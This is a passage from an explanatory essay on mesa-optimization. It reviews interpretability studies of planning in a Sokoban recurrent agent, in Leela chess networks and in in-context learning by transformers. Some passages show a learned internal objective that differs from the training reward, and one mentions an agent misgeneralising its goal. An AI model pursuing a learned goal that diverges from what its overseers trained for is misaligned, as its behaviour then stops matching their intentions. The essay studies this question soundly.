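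Shah was more sceptical. He found the conclusion that larger models are simpler so implausible that it made him doubt the usual account of double descent. He also expected powerful AI systems to have too few parameters to fit their training data exactly, in which case Hubinger's reasoning wouldn't apply to them. Pre-training seems to support that expectation. DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash on at least 28 trillion tokens, or about 50 for every parameter in its main network, and no model of that size could reproduce so much varied text exactly. Later training on a small set of examples may come closer to the conditions Hubinger has in mind. Shah also didn't think the case for mesa-optimization needed double descent, since he regards humans as mesa-optimizers that have too few parameters to fit their training data exactly.

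The experiments on Boolean functions don't support a strong link between size and simplicity either. Wider networks behaved much like narrow ones, and the tests on images suggest that extra layers can weaken the simplicity bias in tanh networks.

Another commenter, John Maxwell, questioned what "simple" means in this argument. In machine learning it often means smooth, so that small changes in the input cause only small changes in the output. In the argument for mesa-optimizers, it means having a short description. A tall square wave, for example, has a short description but isn't smooth. Rounding a network's parameters to fewer digits shortens its description without making the network smoother, while penalizing large parameters makes the network smoother without shortening its description. Vendrov similarly says that gradient descent generalises because it finds functions with a small norm,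 a measure of size, rather than functions with short descriptions.

Maxwell added that even if gradient descent finds compressible functions, and search procedures are compressible, it doesn't follow that gradient descent finds search procedures. Similarly, seeing a cat isn't evidence of a dog just because both are mammals.

A later comment on *Inductive biases stick around* explains why search may not be compressible inside an ordinary network. A search program is short because it contains a loop, a few instructions that the computer runs repeatedly. An ordinary network uses each parameter only once in a forward pass, so it needs a separate copy of the instructions for every repetition. Gradient descent also has to learn the copy in each layer separately.

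This means that, with a single maze, a bias towards short descriptions would favour memorising the path instead of searching for it. Suppose that 400 of the path-finder's 500 bits describe its loop. A network with enough layers to repeat the loop 1,000 times would need 400,000 bits for the copies alone, compared with 1,585 for the stored path. Even the method that doubles the length of its routes would need ten copies, or 4,000 bits if its loop is equally short. The 1,000-step search would need fewer bits only if the network had to solve at least 253 mazes of this length, so the compression argument also depends on varied tasks.

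Transformers use the same parameters at every position in a text, but each layer processes all the positions in parallel during a forward pass, so the calculation at one position can't start from another's result in the same layer. They can repeat a calculation in sequence by writing out intermediate results, because they run the same parameters again for each new token. A recurrent network can repeat a calculation in sequence internally, so it needs only one copy of the loop, which brings the path-finder back down to about 500 bits.

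## A Sokoban agent that learned to plan from reward alone

A recurrent network can repeat a calculation without storing a new copy of it, which makes it a good candidate for learned search. One of the best-understood examples is a small recurrent network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. It had no human games to imitate and no built-in planner, and researchers have since worked out much of how it plans.

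### The puzzle and the network

A Sokoban player moves around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into the wrong corner stays there and the level is lost. Pushing the nearest box onto the nearest target can also block the only route for another box. Since players can't undo a bad push, they do better if they work out the later pushes before making the first.

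In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained several kinds of network on 900,000 randomly generated levels, each with four boxes. A network earned 10 points for solving a level and 1 for pushing a box onto a target. It lost 1 for pushing a box off a target and a small amount for every move. This is model-free reinforcement learning, meaning the network is given no model of what its actions do.

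Their best design, the DRC (deep repeated ConvLSTM), has a memory laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for each square in each of three layers. A layer recalculates a square's numbers mainly from those of the square and its eight neighbours, using the same weights all over the board. The network runs through its three layers three times before each move, and each run is called a tick. It keeps its memory from one move to the next.

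After a billion steps of training, the DRC solved 99 per cent of new levels. A large network without recurrence solved 96 per cent. Three designs whose structure mirrored a planning method, such as tree search, solved between 56 and 84 per cent.

Guez and colleagues deliberately judged planning by behaviour. They found that the DRC coped with unfamiliar levels, learned from fairly few examples and performed better with extra time. When they forced it to stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, it solved about 5 per cent more of the harder levels. But a network that relied on many heuristics might behave the same way, so showing that the DRC planned required evidence from inside the network.

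### Reading the plan

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained their own DRC and looked for two pieces of information about every square: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if it ever did, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it.

Their probes recovered both, far better than similar probes that were given only the board. Each probe read the 32 numbers for a single square in one layer and had only 160 parameters, so the probes were unlikely to be computing the solutions themselves.

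The predicted pushes, drawn as arrows on the board, usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grow over several ticks, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, until the two ends meet, and several routes grow at once. Working from both ends resembles the standard method of bidirectional search.

Some routes also change before the agent acts on them. In one level, the network first planned to push a box down a short corridor, which would have sealed the corridor and blocked the agent from getting behind the box or reaching another one. Within a few ticks, the arrows showed a longer route that avoided the problem. In another level, the network first routed two boxes to the same target, then redirected the one that could go elsewhere.

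These examples come from levels designed to make the plans easy to see, and saying that the network "evaluated" a route is partly an interpretation. In a more systematic test, the agent had to stay still for the first five steps of each of 1,000 levels, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The probes' predictions of what the agent would eventually do became more accurate over those ticks, as expected if the network was improving its plan.

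### Changing the plan

Bush and colleagues tested whether the plan affects behaviour by building levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally takes the short route. They edited its memory to mark the squares on the short route as "never" and to add an arrow pointing towards the long one. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made edits of similar size using probes with random weights.

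| Layer edited | Agent's own route, trained probe | Agent's own route, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits worked surprisingly often, though their success varied widely between random probes. The trained probes did much better in every layer, except for box routes in the first layer, where they did only modestly better.

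In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues ran a stricter test on difficult levels not designed for the test. Their probe predicted over 90 per cent of box pushes 50 moves ahead. Editing the network's memory to send a box in a particular new direction worked 49 per cent of the time. Many of the failures were pushes that would have trapped the box. When they tried all three alternative directions, at least one worked in 82.5 per cent of cases.

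Edits to the agent's own route succeeded in only 21 per cent of cases, even by this more generous measure. The planned box pushes seem to determine most of what the agent does, and its own route matters mainly when the agent is walking between boxes.

### Pacing before acting

Taufeeque and colleagues also found that standing still for six steps raised the agent's success rate by 4.7 per cent. In the levels that the agent solved only with this extra time, it otherwise pushed its first box onto a target about four moves too early. The extra time therefore seems to help by preventing greedy moves that make the level unsolvable.

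The agent sometimes gives itself time to plan by walking in a small circle without touching a box. Each move carries a 0.1-point penalty, but several results suggest that the circling is useful. Most of the circles begin within the first five moves, when the plan is least developed. The plan's accuracy improves by 0.96 points per move while the agent is circling, compared with 0.60 at similar times when it isn't. Forcing the agent to wait for six steps also removed about three quarters of the early circles.

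The researchers also trained agents that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. These agents replaced much of their circling with standing still, and the total time they spent circling or standing still stayed roughly constant.

This behaviour makes sense given the rewards. The agent loses 0.2 points for two wasted moves and gains 10 for solving a level, so if we ignore the discount that training applied to later rewards, pacing is worthwhile when it raises the chance of success by more than 2 percentage points. The penalty for each move was effectively a time penalty, since the agent could only get more computation by making extra moves. It wasn't enough to stop the agent from planning, because mistakes lost many more points than extra moves did.

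### How the network extends and drops paths

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that the plan could be read directly from the network's activity, without probes. The network's three layers each hold 32 numbers for every square, giving 96 channels that each map the whole board. In 59 of them, called path channels, activity on a square mostly means that a box or the agent will later move from there in a particular direction. Erasing what the path channels had stored from the previous move cut the solve rate by 57.6 per cent, whereas erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5 per cent.

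The network builds a route in the path channels roughly as follows.

1. The input weights detect boxes, targets and the agent, and activate a few squares next to them.
2. Other weights spread this activity from square to square. If a box is due to move right from one square, for example, the "right" channel becomes active on the next square too. Weaker weights let a route turn a corner, so routes usually go straight until something stops them.
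3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity. The weights that extend a route also carry this negative activity back along it, which weakens the route as far as the last junction and lets another direction take over.
4. Where several directions are active on the same square, they suppress one another until the strongest remains.

The second step in effect uses part of the game's rules, because the weights encode how each push would change positions. The third step plays the same role as backtracking in an ordinary search program.

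Taufeeque and colleagues tested the last two steps by interfering with them. In one level, they made the negative activity at a wall positive, and the network planned a route through the wall. In another, two routes from a box to its target were equally good, and one normally suppressed the other within a couple of moves. When the researchers removed the connections between the two directions, both stayed active.

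The researchers also used the mechanism to improve the network. It had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, and on much larger ones its planned routes faded before they reached the target. Strengthening the weights that maintain the routes let it solve a 40-by-40 level, but strengthening them too much made its plans chaotic.

This account still doesn't explain when the agent switches from one box to another, or why moving an obstacle slightly sometimes changes the plan for no apparent reason.

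### Is it an internal optimizer?

The agent clearly passes two of the four tests set out earlier. It represents future outcomes, since its memory contains pushes it will make dozens of moves later. It also does better with more computation. The gain can't come from averaging noisy readings, because the agent sees the whole board exactly and the board doesn't change while it waits.

The evidence that the agent compares alternatives is good but less simple. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several plans, evaluating them and choosing the one with the highest value. They concluded, with low confidence, that the agent doesn't do this, because they found no sign of simultaneous plans or of a score for each. The 2025 work found competing routes in the same network design. The network compares directions and pieces of a route on individual squares, but nobody has shown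 that it compares two complete solutions to a level.

The hardest test to judge is whether an objective determines the choice. The agent seems to aim to connect boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues found that it also plans such routes in levels with five or six boxes, and even in levels where they had removed the agent itself, so that no push was possible. A list of learned moves probably would not produce this. The network also outputs an estimate of future reward, but this estimate helps with training and is not used to choose moves.

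Taufeeque and colleagues argue that activity in the path channels acts as an internal value function, with targets adding value and obstacles removing it. They also show that this value function differs from the training reward. They preset the network's memory with two unfinished routes for the same box, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The shorter route would earn more reward, because every move loses points, but the network chose the longer one. It chose the shorter route when the longer one had three squares left to fill in and the shorter one had two.

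The network therefore seems to favour a route that connects quickly and strongly, whatever its length. In normal play, short routes usually connect first, so this preference loses little reward and training puts almost no pressure on the network to change it. The agent that learned to reach red things in a maze with red doors had the same kind of mismatch, though in the Sokoban agent it is harmless.

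Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that agentic mesa-optimizers exist. This is reasonable if growing and pruning routes counts as search. But the 2019 definition also requires an explicitly represented objective, and "the first route to connect wins" could describe how the procedure works rather than an objective. The positions of the targets vary from level to level, so that part of the goal is separate from the agent's learned moves, but the rule that boxes belong on targets seems to be spread over the weights that start, extend and stop routes. A stronger test would be to change that rule, for example so that the agent had to keep boxes off the targets, and see whether it planned equally well.

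### What made planning possible

The agent shows that a network can learn to plan without imitation or great size. It had no human data and only 1.29 million parameters. The main network of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash has about 430,000 times as many.

Within this small range, the number of parameters mattered less than how the network used them. The non-recurrent network that Taufeeque and colleagues trained had 3.07 million parameters but solved 59 per cent of medium-difficulty levels, compared with 77 per cent for the DRC. It also contained a readable plan, which improved from layer to layer, so recurrence isn't necessary for planning. But the non-recurrent network had to rebuild its plan after every move and couldn't use extra time. A smaller DRC, with one layer and one tick per move, also planned, though less far ahead.

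Guez and colleagues found that capacity still helped. Nine separate layers eventually did slightly better on medium-difficulty levels than three layers repeated three times, while one layer repeated nine times did worse. When they trained on only 10,000 levels, the three-layer network's success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on training levels, compared with 33.5 points lower for the smallest DRC. This is some evidence against Shah's suspicion that larger networks would search less, though the larger DRC also had more ticks.

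The evidence that simplicity bias played a role is indirect. The DRC uses the same few weights on every square and at every tick, so it can store a single rule for extending a route and apply it everywhere. But the designers built this sharing into the network, and none of these experiments varied the pressure towards simplicity. The 2024 agent's training did penalize some large values, but Taufeeque and colleagues believe this had essentially no effect.

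The task suited the network unusually well. Sokoban's rules are local, so a network with a memory laid out like the board can compute a route one square at a time. When Guez and colleagues replaced this memory with an ordinary recurrent one without a grid, the network solved only 74 per cent of levels and did no better with extra time. The levels were also too varied to memorise, and an agent that didn't look ahead could make mistakes it couldn't undo.

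Training may also produce this kind of planning easily. A network that can extend a route by even one square can probably handle some short pushes better, although Hubinger and colleagues worried that a search might bring no benefit until most of it was in place. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the competition between directions had formed after 19 million of the 2 billion training steps. They also found similar mechanisms in four more networks that they trained from different random starting points.

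Evidence from other games is more limited. Bush and colleagues report preliminary signs of planning in a DRC that plays Mini PacMan, a simplified version of the arcade game, but they consider it an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

These experiments also don't show whether reward produces planning more readily than imitation does. Guez and colleagues did train DRCs to copy an expert Sokoban agent, and the larger network again generalised better. But they measured only how accurately the networks predicted the expert's moves, which a network could do with or without planning.

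## Chess networks trained to imitate a search program

Krueger argued that a model trained to imitate a planner's decisions should learn to plan. Chess networks trained to imitate a search program can test this more directly than models trained on human text. If a network trained only on the results of the program's searches learns to search, imitation has produced an optimizer.

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, combines a neural network with a tree search that programmers wrote. For any position, the network suggests promising moves and estimates who will win. The search follows these suggestions into future positions, returns most often to the moves that turn out well, and plays the one it has visited most. In training, the network learns to predict how the search divides its visits. If 600 of 800 visits go to a knight move, for example, the network should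 give that move a probability of 75 per cent.

The training data doesn't include the lines of play that the search explored. The network also has to produce its output in a single forward pass, which is far too short to reproduce the search's hundreds of visits one after another. What it learns must therefore differ from the search it imitates.

### Playing without the search

The 2019 discussion between Shah and Hubinger turned partly on how well AlphaZero's network would play with its search switched off.

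*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) measured how much search adds by running a tournament between chess programs. AlphaZero's network alone, playing its top suggestion, had an Elo rating of 1777, compared with 2470 when it could search 400 lines before each move. At that difference, the version with search should score about 98 per cent of the points. Leela's network alone did much better, at 2292, but search still raised its rating to 2858. These ratings are relative to other programs, so they can't be used to check Hubinger's estimate that AlphaZero's network plays at about International Master level.

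Ruoss and colleagues also trained their own transformers to imitate Stockfish, a very strong search program. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish evaluate each legal move in each position for 50 milliseconds. The transformers learned to predict the resulting 15.3 billion estimates of a player's chance of winning after a given move. To choose a move, a short program runs the network on every legal move and plays the one with the highest estimate, so it compares the moves outside the network.

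| Player | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 9 million parameters | 2025 | 88.9% |
| Transformer, 136 million | 2259 | 94.5% |
| Transformer, 270 million | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero's network alone | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero with search | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela's network alone | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela with search | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per move | 2711 | 99.8% |

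Larger transformers played better, as Shah expected, although the last doubling in size added only 40 points. When trained on just 10,000 games, the larger models overfitted, learning details of the training positions that didn't help with new ones.

Ruoss and colleagues also varied the number of layers while keeping the parameter count fixed, since a network might carry out one step of a search in each layer. On a smaller set of puzzles, networks with two layers solved 54.7 per cent, those with four solved 40.5 per cent and those with eight solved 79.5 per cent. Sixteen layers raised this only to 81.3 per cent, and 32 layers did no better than eight. This is evidence against a search that deepens with every layer, but it is weak because keeping the parameter count fixed meant that the deeper networks had narrower layers.

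The largest transformer was more than 400 Elo points below the Stockfish it learned from, and it had trouble finishing games it was winning. In one position, a smaller version passed over a checkmate in three moves for one in five, and it might then have switched to another plan on the next turn. A program that found a checkmate and followed it through would not change plans like this. But the training data partly explain the problem, because every forced checkmate in them had the same value of 100 per cent. Ruoss and colleagues worked around it by letting Stockfish choose the move when the network rated its top five moves above 99 per cent.

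The largest transformer reached a rating of 2895 against people playing fast games on Lichess. Ruoss and colleagues describe this as grandmaster level. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) avoid that label in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, noting that online ratings are much higher than over-the-board ratings and that none of these networks has played at slow time controls.

Even grandmaster strength would not show that a network searches. The transformers can't have memorised the answers, since only 1.33 per cent of the puzzle positions appeared in training, but they could have learned patterns that apply to new positions. Human players learn thousands of such patterns, such as a king trapped behind its own pawns. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that they distilled an approximation of Stockfish's search algorithm into a transformer, but their results show only that the transformer approximates the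 algorithm's output, which it could do by a quite different method.

### Future moves inside Leela

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for signs inside Leela's network that it considers future moves. They studied a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, trained on searches by an earlier Leela model. It keeps a separate set of internal values for each of the 64 squares, which makes it unusually easy to study.

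"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" tests Leela on positions where simple heuristics would probably fail. It starts with 900,000 Lichess puzzles that each have a single winning move, and discards those in which a network with only 390,000 parameters gives any of the player's correct moves more than a 10 per cent chance. It also requires that Leela give each correct move at least 50 per cent, and that the opponent's reply be fairly predictable. About 22,500 puzzles remain. In 83 per cent of them, the opponent's reply lands on the square the player has just moved to, usually because the player has sacrificed a piece there.

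In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The rook move is the third, counting each side's turn as one move. If Leela looks ahead, its internal activity for the h4 square should affect its choice of the knight move.

Jenner and colleagues tested this by making a small change to each position, such as adding a pawn, that spoiled the winning move but hardly affected the small network's choice. They ran Leela on both versions and copied its activity on one square from the altered position into the original. Copying the third move's destination square at layer 10 had an average effect large enough to lower the winning move's probability from 50 to 13 per cent. The largest effect from any unrelated square in each puzzle, averaged across puzzles, would lower it only to about 37 per cent.

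Leela also moves this information between squares using attention heads, the transformer components that copy information from one position to another. One head, L12H12, often copies it from the third move's destination square to the first move's. Removing that connection had a larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 connections together. In over 10 per cent of puzzles, removing it was enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 18 per cent or less.

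Other heads follow how a particular piece moves. Jenner and colleagues found 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. When the third move was a rook move, for example, they stopped the rook heads from passing on information about what the rook would do from its new square. Blocking the heads for the piece that made the third move had an effect at least as large in 60 per cent of the puzzles, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

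Given the first move's destination, a probe predicted the third move's destination with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for the same kind of probe on a network with random parameters. The high figure depends partly on the choice of puzzles, since the third move would be much harder to predict if the opponent had several good replies.

The probe and the interventions give good evidence that Leela represents future moves and uses them. Jenner and colleagues call this look-ahead rather than search because they studied only one line of play in each puzzle and didn't test whether Leela compares several lines.

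### Longer lines and alternatives

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these tests to the fifth and seventh moves. Probes found the seventh move's destination more often in Leela than in a random network, but still not often, and the seventh move seems to be near the limit of Leela's look-ahead. L12H12 also carries information back from later moves. Whether it does so depends mainly on how the moves' destinations are related, and much less on how far ahead the moves are. This suggests that Leela learned a mechanism it can reuse at different points in a line.

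But the mechanism isn't fully general. L12H12 matters most when the opponent captures on the square the player has just moved to, and more in lines that end in checkmate. In some other kinds of puzzle, no single head had a strong effect.

Cruz also studied 609 puzzles with two good first moves, to which Leela gave almost equal probability. Interfering with the third move of one line often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other. This resembles the earlier test for comparison, which makes one plan look worse and checks whether the network switches to another. But a network's move probabilities must add up to 100 per cent, so lowering one raises the others. The result would be the same if Leela judged each line separately and compared only the final scores.

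Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in a newer Leela network, described in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*. They broke the network's internal activity down into simpler features and traced which ones affected each candidate move. The pathways for different moves ran largely in parallel. In one position, White could give checkmate immediately with a queen capture, but the network gave that move 28.8 per cent and ranked a pawn capture higher, at 35.8 per cent. Lin and colleagues traced the mistake to features that put too much weight on defence.

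Judging candidate moves separately and then picking the best is still a form of search, and simple chess programs do it too. It would count as comparing alternatives if each score reflected where that move would lead. Cruz's evidence suggests that the scores sometimes do, but Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

### When Leela finds the right move and drops it

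Leela's top-ranked move changes as a position passes through the network. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, applied Leela's final move-choosing stage to the activity after each layer, skipping the later layers. In one puzzle, greedy captures ranked highest after the early layers, checks and then a quiet rook move ranked highest after later ones, and the winning knight sacrifice ranked highest only in the final output.

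They also had the layers play against one another. The rating rose from 351 at the input to 993 after six layers and only 1117 after twelve, then climbed to 2268 over the last three. L12H12 is in the first of those three layers, so look-ahead may account for part of the late improvement. But the earlier layers may also contain more information than these ratings suggest, in a form that the final stage can't use.

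Leela sometimes finds the right move in an intermediate layer but outputs a different one. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 puzzles where this happened, using nearly the same filters as Jenner and colleagues. Most of the right moves began a sacrifice, and Leela usually played a quiet move instead. Its look-ahead still seemed to work in these puzzles, since probes could predict the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy and interfering with the look-ahead had the expected effects.

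Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a bias towards safe play was overriding the look-ahead. They adjusted the network's activity so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats, and it then solved 71.7 per cent of these puzzles. The same change raised its success rate on ordinary puzzles from 88.6 to 92.4 per cent, although it also caused the network to fail some puzzles.

Leela did not copy these mistakes from the search it was trained to imitate. When Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the same puzzles, it gave the right move an average of 93.1 per cent of its visits. The network had learned to play cautiously, which is probably useful in most games, and did so where the search would not. Krueger expected imitators to approximate a planner imperfectly, but his example was a planner with the wrong goal. Leela instead seems to combine some look-ahead with heuristics that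 can outweigh it.

Leela's network estimates the chance of winning as well as suggesting moves. In 97 per cent of the puzzles that it got wrong in this way, it estimated a higher chance of winning after the right move than after the move it chose. Leela therefore doesn't reliably pick the move that leads to the position it rates highest, which matters for whether an objective determines its choices. The comparison is slightly unfair, because judging those positions takes extra forward passes that the network doesn't have when it chooses.

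Miłosz and colleagues tried to correct the mismatch by training a Leela network further with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for the results of games it played against itself without search. After about 2,000 training steps, the share of puzzles it solved rose from 93.9 to 94.9 per cent, and the share of checkmates in four moves it found rose from 77 to 81 per cent. Its playing strength stayed the same or rose slightly. The additional training mostly promoted moves that the network had already ranked second or third, and recovered none that it had originally given a probability below about 5 per cent. In this short run, reinforcement learning helped the network make better use of what it had learned by imitation, but there is little sign that it added a new ability to look ahead.

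Another network, trained only on puzzles, became the best at tactics but lost roughly 260 rating points. Nearly all the evidence for look-ahead in Leela comes from puzzles, so we can infer little from it about how much look-ahead contributes to ordinary games.

### Imitating the search itself

Leela and the Stockfish imitators learned from the results of a search. Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, also trained a model on the steps of a search. They first trained a 2.7-billion-parameter transformer, of the kind used for language, only on text about chess, Connect Four, Hex and a chess variant with shuffled starting positions. Given a position, it could list the legal moves, estimate the value of each and write out the resulting position.

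In the first setup, an ordinary program ran a tree search that called the model. With 2,000 simulations per move, the search raised the model's estimated chess rating from 2923 to 3209.

The second method trains the model to produce search trees written as text. The trees follow the minimax rule, which assumes that each side picks its best move and therefore values a move by the position after the opponent's best reply. The prompt sets the depth of the search and its breadth, the number of moves to consider at each point. The model then writes the tree, carries the values back to the starting position and states its chosen move, without an outside program directing the search.

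In one example, the model first gave the highest value to a move to d6. It then explored its top three moves one step further and switched to a capture on g6, the only winning move. The model's rating rose as the prompt asked for larger trees, up to four moves wide and two deep (at most 21 positions, including the first). In a sample of 5,980 positions, it produced a tree of the requested shape 99.6 per cent of the time.

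This model comes much closer to passing all four tests than Leela does. It writes down future positions, compares several moves, chooses by estimated value and does better with more computation. Researchers could check whether the written values determine its choice by changing one partway through and seeing whether the final move changes.

The result supports the claim that imitating an optimizer can produce one, but the conditions were very favourable. The researchers supplied complete records of the search, and the prompt specified how much the model should search. Most human text leaves out the planning behind it, so it is more like Leela's training data.

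### Compressed search or a store of patterns

Through imitation, Leela may have learned a compressed search, which works out where a few promising lines lead and uses the results to choose a move. The other main explanation is that it learned a very large number of patterns, some of which extend over several moves.

The second explanation is harder to rule out than it seems. Suppose Leela has learned that a knight sacrifice on g6 works when a rook can reach the h-file and the king has no escape. To recognise this pattern, it would have to check whether the rook can reach h4. A probe could then find the rook move, and interfering with h4 would make Leela less likely to choose the sacrifice, even though it had only matched a pattern. The differences between kinds of puzzle also fit this explanation well.

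The piece-movement heads and the reuse of L12H12 at different distances are better evidence for compressed search, because both look like general rules that Leela applies to many lines. The piece-movement heads are spread through all the layers, as expected if an ordinary network needs a separate copy of a rule for each use. Leela most likely combines general mechanisms for following short, forcing lines with many patterns that determine which lines it follows and how much their results count.

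It is also unclear how much of this look-ahead comes from imitating a search. Good chess may require some look-ahead whatever the source of the training data, and the Sokoban agent learned to plan from reward alone. A fairer comparison would train two identical networks on the same positions, one to imitate a search and the other from the results of its own games, and then test whether each represents future moves internally.

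Cruz suggests testing look-ahead on modified versions of chess, which could help to separate the two explanations. An experimenter could change how knights move and retrain Leela only on positions where the new move matters immediately, such as those where a knight can capture something. The experimenter would then test Leela on puzzles where the new knight move comes two moves later. Leela should solve many of these without further practice if it follows lines of play using general knowledge of how pieces move, but it would have to learn each new tactic separately if it relies on stored patterns.

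Success would be strong evidence for compressed search, but a failure would be harder to interpret because the retraining might update only the knight heads that Leela uses for immediate moves. The experimenter could then change the remaining knight heads directly. If Leela still missed the later tactics, stored patterns would be the better explanation.

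## Transformers that learn an optimization procedure from examples

The experiments on Leela leave room for doubt partly because nobody knows exactly what a search for chess moves would look like inside a transformer. With a simpler task, researchers can write down weights that would carry out an optimization procedure, then check whether training produces the same weights. They have done this for in-context learning, where a model uses examples in its input to get better at a task while its weights stay fixed. For example, a language model given a few English words with their French translations will often translate the next English word.

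In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) proposed that a transformer learns from examples in its input by fitting a small model to them. This model would exist only in the network's activations while it processes that input. Gradient descent would slowly set the network's parameters during training, and would also set the small model's parameters within a single forward pass.

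### One step of gradient descent in one layer

Suppose the input contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), followed by 3, and the network has to predict the number paired with it. The small model multiplies its input by a weight w. Each pair's second number is double its first, so w should be 2 and the answer 6.

Gradient descent starts from w = 0 and tries to reduce the error

½(2 − w × 1)² + ½(4 − w × 2)²

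Each bracket is a miss, the difference between an answer and the model's prediction. To take a step, gradient descent multiplies each miss by its input, adds up the results, multiplies the total by a learning rate and adds this to w. At w = 0 the misses are 2 and 4, so the total is 2 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 10. With a rate of 0.1, w becomes 1.0. The misses are now 1 and 2, the total is 5, and w becomes 1.5. The prediction for 3 therefore goes from 0 to 3 and then to 4.5, and every further step halves the remaining distance to 6. (The 2022 paper averages the error over the examples instead of adding it up, which only changes the rate.)

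An attention layer can make the same calculation. It computes a key and a value for each token, and a query for the token it is updating. It multiplies the query by each key, weights the values by the results, and adds them up. In a standard transformer, a function called softmax first turns these products into positive weights that add up to 1. Linear attention skips softmax and uses the products themselves as weights.

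Let the keys be the inputs of the two examples, the values their answers, and the query the new input, 3. With a final scaling of 0.1, the layer computes

0.1 × [2 × (1 × 3) + 4 × (2 × 3)] = 0.1 × 30 = 3

This is the prediction after one step of gradient descent. The layer gets this answer without computing w as a separate number, because multiplying by 3 before adding up the examples gives the same result as multiplying afterwards.

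The second step uses the errors left by the first step instead of the original answers. The first layer can compute these errors by making the same calculation for each example and subtracting the prediction from the answer. This changes (1, 2) to (1, 1) and (2, 4) to (2, 2). The second layer then adds 0.1 × [1 × (1 × 3) + 2 × (2 × 3)] = 1.5 to the prediction, bringing it to 4.5. A network with more layers can take more steps.

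### Whether training finds this procedure

Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of linear attention on random tasks. Each task had a new rule and ten examples, each with ten input numbers and one answer. The trained layer's predictions were almost identical to those of one gradient descent step with the best possible learning rate. After a simple rescaling, its weights were so close to the constructed weights that averaging the two sets left the error unchanged. On inputs larger than any in training, the layer's error grew just as gradient descent's did. The layer had learned to take one step, but when the researchers applied it repeatedly with slightly smaller steps, it kept lowering the error as quickly as gradient descent did.

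Later proofs make this less surprising. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (Ahn, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) shows that the best possible single layer of linear attention takes one step of gradient descent, adjusted for how the inputs vary. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) makes a similar claim in its title. A linear attention layer can do little more than add up products of keys, queries and values, so there were few other procedures it could have learned.

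The 2022 experiments also differed from language modelling because the network had to predict only the final answer, and in most of them each example had its input and answer already joined in one token. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) instead trained transformers to predict every next item in a sequence, where each item was a list of numbers. In the simplest version, a hidden matrix turned each item into the next, with some noise. Every sequence had a new random matrix, so memorising one did not help. A network could predict well only by estimating the matrix from the items so far, treating each item and its successor as an example.

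The networks learned to build these examples themselves by copying the previous item into the current token in the first layer. A probe could recover that item almost perfectly from the layer's output. When the researchers gave a single linear layer ready-made pairs, it again learned a nearly exact step of gradient descent. They could also describe each attention head of a deeper linear network with 16 numbers instead of 3,200 and lose almost no accuracy.

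Taking several steps is harder for a network that reads from left to right, because it can't use later examples when it processes an earlier one. In the doubling task, the first layer would process the pair (1, 2) without using (2, 4), leaving an error of 1.8 on that pair instead of 1. The second layer would then predict 4.74 instead of 4.5. That is closer to the correct answer, 6, but the procedure is no longer ordinary gradient descent, and the researchers expected it to be slower in general.

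They got round the problem by having the earlier layers rescale the new input so that a single step gives the best fit. In the doubling task, the right number to divide by is 1² + 2² = 5. Dividing the new input, 3, by 5 gives 0.6, and 0.6 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 6. This amounts to choosing a better learning rate when each input is a single number, but with many numbers per input it also corrects for the examples varying more in some directions than in others. Attention layers can approximate the division a little at a time.

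A standard seven-layer transformer with softmax seemed to work in roughly this way. As the sequence got longer, the transformer's error fell almost exactly as the error from seven steps of the procedure did. The researchers had tuned those steps for accuracy, not to resemble the network. Probes recovered the rescaled input more accurately from later layers. When the items had enough dimensions, replacing any one softmax layer after the first with a linear layer barely changed the error.

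The evidence is strongest for the single linear layer, because its weights match the construction. For the full transformer, the evidence is mainly probes, which have their usual limits, and similar error curves, which a different procedure could also produce. The researchers tested one alternative, in which the network finds the most similar earlier item and copies what followed it. This method gets much worse as the items gain dimensions, whereas fitting a model hardly does.

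### Doubts about language models

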